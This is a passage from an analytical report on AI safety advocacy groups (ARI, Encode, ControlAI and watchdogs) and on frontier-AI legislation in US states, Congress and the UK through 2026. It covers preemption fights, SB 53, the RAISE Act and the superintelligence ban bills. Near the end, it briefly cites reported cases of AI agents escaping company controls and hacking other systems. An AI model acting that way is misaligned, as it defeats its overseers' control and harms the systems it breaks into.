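Anton Leicht makes a more specific case against ARI in *The Flood*, an essay from July 2026. In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released a draft bill that would write the strongest state rules for frontier AI into federal law and strengthen CAISI. In exchange, it would block many state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). ARI, which is connected to the election network Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight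 vigil for dead children.

Leicht thinks ARI's alliances make such a trade nearly impossible, because child safety groups and labor unions would gain little from better rules for frontier AI and could lose state laws they care about. He also fears that politicians who want to work on AI safety will see what happened to Trahan and avoid compromises. He concedes that he liked the draft, that it probably would not have passed anyway, and that ARI's approach is a reasonable bet on getting a better deal later.

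ARI argues that breadth wins. MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* reports that, after the 2025 vote, Carson said the moratorium failed because it threatened so many laws voters valued that it mobilized people across the country. That explanation is persuasive for the moratorium, which offered nothing in return, but less so for the 2026 Obernolte–Trahan draft. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* reports that Carson had said in June 2025 there was room to discuss overriding "a targeted set of state AI laws" as part of a federal framework. The draft offered such a framework, though ARI could fairly object that it overrode far more than a targeted set.

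Later events give some support to ARI's strategy of waiting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would still override state laws, but its federal rules would be tougher than those in June's draft. Alarming AI incidents that summer probably contributed more to this change than ARI's advertisements did.

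### From voluntary standards to binding rules

ARI's requests have become much stronger since 2024. The later ones appear in its August 2026 framework for frontier AI and in a joint letter to the Senate that it signed in September.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Voluntary, developed at NIST | Binding, set by the government |
| Audits | A board to oversee outside auditors | Mandatory and independent |
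| Dangerous models | Government testing before release | Government can ask a court to halt a system |
| Description of the risk | "Emerging risks" | "Catastrophic and plausibly existential" |

The framework is better evidence of ARI's views than the letter, which 19 other organizations also signed. Some of ARI's early ideas, such as the customer checks for cloud companies, would have been mandatory too. The biggest change is that ARI now wants the government to be able to overrule developers on whether a model is safe enough, a decision it left largely to them in 2024. Its allies have changed as well. Dozens of companies signed the 2024 letter about the AI Safety Institute, but no AI developer signed the September 2026 letter.

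This shift also brought ARI closer to what Congress was already discussing. The Senate negotiators' interest in blocking unsafe models had become public two days before the letter. ARI depends on being useful to lawmakers, so it has good reason not to ask for much more than they would consider. By 2026, they were open to much stronger measures than they had been two years earlier.

ARI has become less flexible on preemption. In the letter, it and the other signers asked Congress to set minimum rules that states could exceed. The same month, it announced a program to advocate for AI policy in all 50 states, with a dozen new staff. Rocco reports in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative* that Carson said the states could "no longer be treated as a secondary front". Once ARI has staff in state capitals, it will have even more reason to refuse a deal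 that trades state laws for federal ones.

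## Encode: from student movement to legislative sponsor

Encode was lobbying in state capitals more than two years before Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) announced its program there. Sneha Revanur, then a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, founded it in July 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure on bail. By mid-2026 it had ten staff and had worked on laws for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in California, New York and Illinois. It also lobbies Congress and takes sides in company disputes. It filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025.

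### From bail algorithms to catastrophic risk

The ballot measure, Proposition 25, would have replaced cash bail with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Revanur had read about racial bias in such software. She and 15 other teenagers, most of whom she knew from school, organized town halls to oppose it, according to KION's *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*. Voters rejected the measure, and The Williams Record reports that the win encouraged the volunteers to continue as a permanent group, Encode Justice.

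The group first worked on digital rights and algorithmic bias. The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* compared Revanur's ambitions in 2021 to Greta Thunberg's climate movement. By June 2024 Encode Justice had more than 1,000 high school and college students in over 40 states and 30 countries, according to EFF (2024), a digital rights organization that worked with its chapters.

Revanur changed her mind about the main danger of AI after ChatGPT came out during her first year at college. She told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that she had first worried about AI that did not work well enough, such as biased software that judges trusted too much. Friends had failed to interest her in catastrophic risk. Using language models every day persuaded her that she had badly underestimated the technology, and she now thinks society is making the same mistake.

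By early 2024 the group was sponsoring SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Its website still used the name Encode Justice in November 2024, but the group had become "Encode" by 1 January 2025, when SiliconANGLE's *Encode and the 'godfather of AI' join Elon Musk's bid* (2025) reported on the OpenAI brief. The old name suited a campaign about bail better than one about bioweapons, but the group seems never to have explained the change publicly.

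### Do the chapters still matter?

A youth movement can give a lobbyist constituents in many districts and help the lobbyist answer congressional staff who ask whom the group represents. It also attracts reporters. Revanur was the youngest person on TIME's first list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode could get many people to call their members of Congress, but that unpaid students were hard to motivate and their efforts rarely produced the political results she wanted. She had also become wary of claiming to speak for the public, whose views on AI vary and are often half-formed. Encode now looks for groups that already have firm views, such as parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death, and helps them speak for themselves.

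In November 2025 Encode's *Our Chapters* still claimed 1,300 students. The projects it featured included a summit on AI startups at Berkeley and a French chapter's advice to the European Commission, work very different from negotiating a bill. By August 2026 Encode's homepage described "a small advocacy team". The chapters now seem to matter more for the group's reputation than for its lobbying.

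They may have contributed most by supplying staff. Sunny Gandhi, now co-executive director, was already a vice president of Encode as an undergraduate, according to Encode's *Sunny Gandhi*. Other employees came from conventional policy jobs. Encode's mid-2026 staff list includes Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail, lawyers who had worked at the CAIS Action Fund, and Seve Christian, who spent seven years in California's legislature and was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law.

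The group was smaller a year earlier, though its exact size is unclear. *Small Nonprofit Accuses OpenAI of Intimidation Tactics Over AI Safety Law* (fundsforNGOs, 2025) called it a three-person nonprofit that October. That count is probably too low, since four of the current staff worked on that year's campaigns.

### Turning company promises into law

Encode usually takes a safety practice that a few AI companies already follow voluntarily and tries to make it mandatory for all of them. Companies that already follow the practice have less reason to fight the bill, and their competitors can no longer gain by skipping it. The Center for AI Policy instead asked for a new permit system. Revanur suspects that even SB 1047 went too far too soon, because any mention of liability provoked opposition. She expects to ask for tougher rules as AI becomes more dangerous, possibly after an accident or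 attack that shocks politicians.

Encode was one of three sponsors of SB 53, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections. On 9 July, Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 based on the report.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.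 Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the bill sets no particular safety standard. A company must describe its precautions truthfully, but weak precautions could still satisfy the law.

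To reduce opposition, legislators had made several cuts before the final vote:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.
- They dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

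### What Encode contributed to SB 53

As a sponsor, Encode took part in negotiating the bill's text, which Revanur says outside groups rarely get to do in other states. Its July press release, Encode (2025), carried endorsements of the bill from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom in favor of the bill, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* names Encode as one of the main forces behind that coalition.

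Revanur is proudest of the rules on internal deployment, which cover models that a company uses itself, including unreleased ones. She says that industry tried to remove these rules and that they survived mainly because of Encode's negotiating. The rules matter because a company's most capable model may be unavailable to outsiders. Large developers must send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. But a late amendment made those summaries confidential, so independent researchers can't check them.

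The bill might well have passed without Encode. Revanur concedes that legislators were already more worried about AI by 2025 and that Newsom's working group supplied the core of the text. Anthropic supported the bill, and OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition. But Revanur argues that the fight over SB 1047 led Newsom to convene the working group and gave Encode the allies it used a year later. The sequence of events supports her, though it also counts against her suspicion that SB 1047 was too aggressive, because a milder bill might not have prompted Newsom to convene the group.

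### The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. Encode campaigned for the bill but claims less influence over its text than it claims to have had in California. Encode's profile of its other co-executive director, *Adam Billen*, credits him with "moving" both the RAISE Act and SB 53.

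Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York governors can negotiate changes, known as chapter amendments, to a bill that has already passed. Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the bill's text with SB 53's. She argued that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

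Legislators accepted California's text as the base and won back some of their own provisions (City & State New York, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025).

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of who is covered | Revenue | Computing cost | Revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
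| What a company must report | Incidents that have happened | Also threats it believes are imminent | Also incidents it reasonably believes have happened |
| Release of unsafe models | No ban | Banned | No ban |

The revenue test mattered because some developers spend heavily on training but earn little, and because it excludes Chinese companies with lower revenues. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. She signed the agreed changes on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Government Technology.

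Calvin blames OpenAI for much of the weakening. In a Politico article that Encode reposted, he said the company had pressed Hochul to follow California's law closely. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, told Politico that his lobbyists had been particularly successful working through the two governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had shaped the governor's decisions.

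New York gained an AI office in its Department of Financial Services, with the power to write rules. This fits Revanur's main argument for state laws, which is that they give states officials who can act quickly if Congress does not. She accepts that requiring safety plans changes little at first, because many companies were already publishing them. Her argument is more convincing for New York than for California, where legislators took away the attorney general's power to update the law's coverage. She also admits that states lack expertise and may struggle to protect companies' secrets. Encode now works on getting the new offices enough money and qualified staff.

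### Do weak laws hold back stronger ones?

A modest first law can become the limit of what other governments will consider, as when Hochul used SB 53 to replace a stricter bill. Revanur argues that a first law more often makes the next one easier to pass, because governors see a colleague sign an AI bill, withstand the lobbying and get credit for it.

A 2026 Illinois law supports her side. Signed by Governor JB Pritzker, it has reporting rules like New York's and is the first state law to require third-party audits. California had cut an audit requirement from SB 53 a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, though Calvin said he would have expected OpenAI to push for a version without audits. California has since adopted a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial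 Intelligence Safety Risks*).

OpenAI also wants states to copy one another. Under the plan Lehane calls "reverse federalism", enough large states would pass matching laws to create a national standard without Congress. Encode wants each state to go further than the last. New York and Illinois both did, but their laws still rely mainly on disclosure, reporting and outside checks. The New York sponsors had to give up a much stronger rule that would have banned the release of unsafe models.

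### The petition to Lori Trahan

Congress could override all these laws through preemption. During the 2025 fight over a ten-year ban on state AI rules, Encode led five open letters in six weeks. By Encode's count, the letters represented more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. Billen now coordinates hundreds of allies through monthly calls. Revanur says opponents of preemption will negotiate only over a federal law stronger than the state laws it would replace. She also wants more resources for the federal AI testing center.

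In 2026 Encode joined ARI, Demand Progress, Design It For Us, Public Citizen and a local Indivisible group in petitioning Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who was negotiating with House Republicans over a federal AI bill. The groups asked her not to cosponsor any bill that would ban state AI laws. The petition had more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters, according to the press release on Encode's site, which did not include a figure for her district. Billen said that freezing state action would leave children, families and workers more exposed to harm.

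The petition does not seem to have changed her mind, since she and Jay Obernolte later released their draft preempting many state laws. Politico reported the draft's arrival in Congress on 4 June (cited in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Two weeks later, Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups asked congressional leaders to reject it (MLex, 2026, *Consumer groups warn against US Congress killing state AI enforcement*).

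### Present harms and catastrophic risk together

Encode's front page lists bioweapons, harm to children, loss of liberty and AI that escapes human control as concerns. Its federal record is just as broad. It helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act against AI-generated nude images, and limits on AI in nuclear weapons operations through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025.

The 80,000 Hours interviewer raised the common criticism that a coalition with such different interests may pursue only what everyone can accept and so neglect catastrophic risk. Revanur called the concern fair but said it applies less to preemption, since people with different goals can easily oppose the same bill. On other bills, Encode sets limits on what it will support. Calvin, for example, checks child safety bills for threats to free speech, even when an ally wants Encode's endorsement. Revanur says allies who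 trust Encode will listen when it disagrees with them. In an earlier podcast, the Future of Life Institute summarized her view that the division between AI ethics and AI safety is illusory.

SB 53 is good evidence for her view. Youth safety groups campaigned for the bill even though its safety rules are about catastrophic risk, and they did not ask Encode to give up its main subject. Legislators made the major cuts to satisfy the bill's opponents.

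The Massachusetts campaign is further evidence for the critics' view. The six organizations' statements mentioned chatbots, deepfakes, data breaches and election interference, but not loss of human control. By exempting the relevant state laws from preemption, Trahan could have answered all of those complaints without making frontier AI any safer.

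## ControlAI: asking lawmakers to ban superintelligence

ControlAI campaigns solely to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, and wants an international ban on building it. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation seek allies with many different complaints about AI, but ControlAI counts it as a failure if its staff spend time on job losses or AI ethics. It started in London and has worked mostly with British lawmakers. In September 2026 a Labour MP introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in the UK, but the government declined to support it.

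### From Conjecture to a single demand

Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at the London AI safety company Conjecture, founded ControlAI in October 2023. Conjecture co-founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour have since joined the effort. Leahy directs ControlAI's US work, and Alfour co-wrote its fundraising plan. ControlAI is a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, according to ControlAI's *About Us*.

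By mid-2024 ControlAI had run three campaigns in quick succession, including one against deepfakes. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call the deepfakes campaign sincere but say the group has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024. They think a ban would make countries give up economic and military advantages, so officials will be tempted to settle for half-measures. In their view, only people who understand that superintelligence could kill everyone will resist.

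They cite environmentalism as a warning, arguing that the movement welcomed anyone with good feelings about the environment, became entangled with anti-capitalist groups, and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change.

### From a cold approach to a bill

ControlAI models its work on a sales funnel, in which a company tracks how many people move from each step to the next. Its staff contact every lawmaker in a legislature, including those who have never shown an interest in AI. They brief anyone who agrees to meet, explain that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and then ask the lawmaker to publicly support a short statement. Later they ask supporters for something harder, such as a speech, a debate, an amendment or a bill.

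The British statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and AI company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority. It praises specialized AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

That is a much milder request than ControlAI's own goal, since the statement doesn't mention a ban. Labour had promised such regulation in its election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without going beyond party policy. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government still had not introduced a bill more than a year after that promise.

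ControlAI measures each step with a number that a new employee can try to raise. It first counted signatures, then also public declarations by lawmakers it had briefed. A declaration counts only if it mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence, and the British total had reached 21 when Miotti and his co-authors wrote their plan. They believe clear targets let them hire people without political contacts and stop staff from fooling themselves about progress. When a reader of the plan pointed out that targets can distort a group's work once people chase the number for its own sake, the authors replied that they had already changed their goals to track more closely what they cared about.

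ControlAI also uses videos and message tools to add pressure on lawmakers from their constituents. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported 14 videos made with creators who together had more than 20 million subscribers. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's website to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers.

### Results by spring 2026

ControlAI began contacting British lawmakers in December 2024. A year later, more than 100 lawmakers supported its campaign, including a former AI minister and a former defense secretary, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The group had fewer than 15 staff in 2025.

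| Date | Result | Size of the group it came from |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers briefed | All countries where ControlAI works |
| March 2026 | More than 90 US congressional offices briefed | 535 voting members of Congress |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 UK signatories | About 1,700 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures |

ControlAI says that about half the UK lawmakers it briefs then support its campaign. The most detailed analysis of its British work, by lgonza and a co-author, puts the rate at 48.5%, counting only lawmakers who had a meeting and did not already support the cause. At that rate, the roughly 160 meetings would have produced about 80 signatures, which suggests that perhaps a third of the 125 signatories joined in some other way. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about superintelligence are also probably easier to persuade than those who ignore the invitation.

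Messages from constituents account for few of the signatures. British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these led directly to only five to ten signatures.

### How impressive are 125 signatures?

lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the analysis. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism, but it makes them friendly assessors, and their data on ControlAI came largely from the group itself.

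They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns on how fast each recruited lawmakers, how many staff it had, and how familiar its issue was at the start. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient. It had about three policy advisers in the UK and no parliamentary contacts when it began, and it recruited about 94 lawmakers a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign they consider probably the closest match, averaged about 45.

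Some of the other comparisons look less favorable to ControlAI when examined closely. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. Only 93 of ControlAI's 125 supporters sat in the UK Parliament, and roughly half of those were unelected members of the House of Lords. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast, though it had well-connected leaders and a cause that was already popular.

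lgonza also reports that ControlAI had reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords combined, but 32 of the signatories belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Counting those legislatures' members as well lowers the share to a little over 7%.

The analysis rates ControlAI's request as a "high" level of commitment, which seems generous for a statement asking the government to keep a manifesto promise. Fast recruitment is also weak evidence that a law will follow. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, a weaker commitment than ControlAI's statement. But about 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organizations had joined the coalition. The government put a climate bill on its agenda 18 months after the campaign began,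 and the bill became law in 2008.

ControlAI had recruited few people with power over government policy. It briefed the prime minister's office, but most of its contacts were backbench MPs and peers, who can raise an issue but rarely decide policy. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers at the technology department recorded 314 with industry and its supporters and none with ControlAI. lgonza cites these figures to show how strong the opposition was, but notes that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

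### What the House of Lords made of a moratorium

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support and asked the government to seek an international moratorium.

Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War and had banned chemical weapons in the 1990s. He also cited the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. He thought Britain could again settle a moral question before the technology arrived.

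Other speakers accepted the danger but disagreed about the remedy, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. A Liberal Democrat peer and the Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one would be highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent, considered a moratorium unenforceable and wanted the government to consult on forcing companies to open their models for testing. A Labour peer hoped ministers would confirm that they had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

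### Should advocates talk about extinction?

Miotti and colleagues favor telling lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction, because most politicians have never heard of it. By the time they wrote their plan, ControlAI had held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, and in most of them nobody had explained the risk to the lawmaker before. They also think caution makes advocates less credible, because politicians don't expect someone who fears the death of everyone on Earth to sign one statement and then move on to other topics.

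The British results show that a group can talk about extinction without losing its audience. They don't show that doing so works better than another approach, because nobody has briefed similar lawmakers without mentioning extinction and compared the results. They also fit the experience of the Center for AI Policy, which spoke frankly about extinction in Washington but found that raising a ban ended meetings. ControlAI's briefings mention extinction too, but the first thing it asks British lawmakers to sign leaves out the ban, and this more modest request may make the frightening argument easier to accept.

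Politicians who support ControlAI's cause often present it as a matter of national security. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced ControlAI's bill, told the Commons that superintelligence would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and would threaten British sovereignty. His language was closer to the CAIS Action Fund's than to a warning about extinction, though he was asking for something far more drastic than chip tracking.

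A more serious objection is that the message could persuade governments that AI is powerful without persuading them to stop. Readers of ControlAI's plan pointed out that warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. One argued that politicians seek power, so convincing them that AI could be a superweapon would start a race to build it for war and social control. He wanted a mass movement able to overrule political leaders.

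The authors replied that the founders of those companies were entrepreneurs and researchers who would have started businesses and done research anyway. They argued that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favor caution if those people understand the risk. They also stressed that superintelligence would not give its owners power, because it would escape their control. One author added that he knew of no plan for a robust ban that didn't involve mass awareness.

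This last reply shows that awareness may be necessary for a ban, but not that the campaign would help if it failed to win one. A government might believe what ControlAI says about military power but doubt what it says about losing control. Years earlier, Luke Muehlhauser had given this kind of uncertainty about whether an effort would help or do harm as a reason not to fund AI legislation. The danger is probably smaller now, because governments already know that AI has military uses, and ControlAI at least explains in its briefings why they might not be able to use superintelligence safely.

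### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI sees Britain as its proof of concept and has tried the same method elsewhere. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. ControlAI says this work led to several parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Miotti and Leahy testified, as did experts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI also had one employee in Germany. The number of lawmakers briefed across the two countries rose from about 50 to more than 100 in the first months of 2026.

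Progress in Washington is harder to judge. In five months, with about one employee for most of that time, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress in person and more than 90 congressional offices. On its page about its American work, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings of members and staff since mid-2025. These numbers show that the group can get meetings, but unlike the British figures, they don't measure how many people agreed with it afterwards.

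The American operation campaigns only for a ban on superintelligence, even when other campaigns might offer allies. Many voters support moratoriums on data centers, but ControlAI doesn't because it thinks they fail to address extinction risk. A domestic moratorium would not stop a company or government from building superintelligence somewhere else.

One reader of the plan thought at least 90% of ControlAI's growth should be in the United States, because Congress would ignore a British or Canadian example. ControlAI agreed that the US needed the largest staff and planned to spend 60% of its advertising money there. But it thought two or three highly motivated middle powers could start negotiations that the US government might later take over.

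### The $50 million plan

In 2026 ControlAI asked major donors for enough money to run on about $50 million a year, though it said the figure could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. With that budget it would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, aiming to reach every member within three to six months. Another six would work on state legislatures. It would more than triple its British work and try to match the current level of that work in the other G7 countries and the European Union.

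About $16 million would go to advertising. At YouTube's average price of roughly $9 per thousand views, that would buy about 1.8 billion views. Marketers commonly assume people must see a message seven to ten times to remember it, so ControlAI might concentrate on a small part of the public. Even with 800 million views, it could show its ads to a tenth of American adults about 30 times each.

The group also hoped to grow from 180,000 email subscribers to 2 million supporters within a year. About 2% of subscribers currently act on each request to contact a lawmaker. If that rate held with 2 million supporters, about 40,000 people would act on each request.

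Miotti and colleagues put the chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. They describe the numbers as mostly gut feeling but list six barriers that they considered:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its estimates of costs, such as the price of advertising, turn out to be right.
- The method works on a larger scale, and donors keep paying for it.
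- The issue becomes one of the ten most important to the public in the US and two or three other major countries.
- Governments that support a ban understand the reason for it well enough to design it properly.
- The US and China join, or the countries that do join can deter everyone else.

In replies to readers, one author said that two of the authors had guessed separately and reached similar figures. He first estimated the chance of passing each barrier, assuming success at the previous ones. He then went with his instinct instead, because adding more barriers can make such an estimate as low as one likes. The exercise had lowered his guess slightly.

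A 10% chance of clearing all six barriers requires an average chance of about 68% at each one. If the chance at each were 50%, the overall chance would be less than 2%. The fourth barrier alone looks difficult, since AI still ranked low among American voters' concerns in September 2026.

Some readers objected to the original title's claim of a 10% chance for $50 million. One asked for a record of the group's earlier forecasts, such as annual reports showing whether it had predicted its costs and results correctly. Others replied that people in AI safety routinely give probabilities based on gut feeling. ControlAI changed the title but did not explain in the plan why the chance should be 10% rather than 1%. Donors can more easily check its smaller predictions, such as how many supporters it will have in a year.

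The plan also depends on facing little organized opposition. Miotti and colleagues expect to need less than the roughly $400 million that the two sides in American abortion campaigns spent in 2024, because almost nobody wants to risk extinction. But people may oppose a ban because they think the risk is small or that China would ignore the agreement, and AI companies would lose a product that several of them are racing to build. Miotti and colleagues expect companies to spend heavily on spreading doubt whether or not ControlAI grows, which makes the campaign look more like the expensive contests they hope to avoid.

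### The ban bills of September 2026

ControlAI's first attempt to change British law was an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in March 2026. Sobel drafted it with the group's input, and MPs from three parties supported it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could have given superintelligence its first legal definition.

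ControlAI then went much further and wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to propose legislation. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

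US Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat, were working on a ban at the same time. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

| | UK bill | US bill |
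|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading human authorities | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Less advanced AI | Monitors and restricts the steps that lead to superintelligence | Pauses advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules |
| Penalties | Large fines or prison | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
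| Other countries | Government must seek a global ban | US policy is to seek international agreements |

The definitions have opposite weaknesses. Under the British definition, officials may not be able to tell whether a system is dangerous enough to meet it until someone has built the system, so the bill relies heavily on controlling earlier steps. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, includes AI that merely matches people across many tasks, so companies could reasonably fear that it would cover systems they already sell.

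Current employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, endorsed the American bill. But in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Its sponsors come from the American left, which could make a ban look like a progressive cause. ControlAI's British supporters, by contrast, come from all the main parties, and the group describes itself as strictly nonpartisan.

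ControlAI's part in the American bill is unclear. The group says it has written a draft bill for the United States, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the group was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, doesn't mention ControlAI. It refers to recent cases of AI agents escaping company controls and hacking other systems, which gave politicians a reason to act whether or not ControlAI had lobbied them.

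The Center for AI Policy had expected a "warning shot" to open the way for legislation. The essay *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published on the day Sanders unveiled his bill, urged governments to act before another, worse warning shot came.

### The British government's answer

The government had rejected Sobel's bill before he presented it. The government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

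Three days later, in a letter that ControlAI published, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the signatories included 15 former ministers. In May, 93 members of the two Houses had supported the milder statement. The two lists may not fully overlap, but many British lawmakers who accept ControlAI's argument also seem willing to endorse a ban.

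Burnham later adopted some of the campaign's concerns but not its call for a ban. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI able to improve itself was bringing the world to a dangerous tipping point, and that people must always keep control of AI. He proposed an international "Manchester Compact" based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out these principles and doesn't propose a ban. It also includes a promise to pass the cybersecurity bill, with a government amendment on whether the new rules should cover public services.

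ControlAI had spent almost two years telling politicians about loss of control, which may have made Burnham's position easier to take. But in the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he gave other reasons for it, crediting a letter from the government's AI Security Institute and conversations with AI companies and other world leaders. He said even people in the companies had told him intervention was needed.

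## Watchdog groups and OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas

Watchdog groups pressure AI companies directly instead of waiting for new laws. They compare companies' safety promises with what the companies do, and publish the differences. Tyler Johnston founded one of these groups, The Midas Project, in 2024. OpenAI served him with a subpoena for documents in August 2025. It also subpoenaed Encode and at least five other nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure. OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk, who was suing the company, might be behind the groups.

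### How a watchdog works

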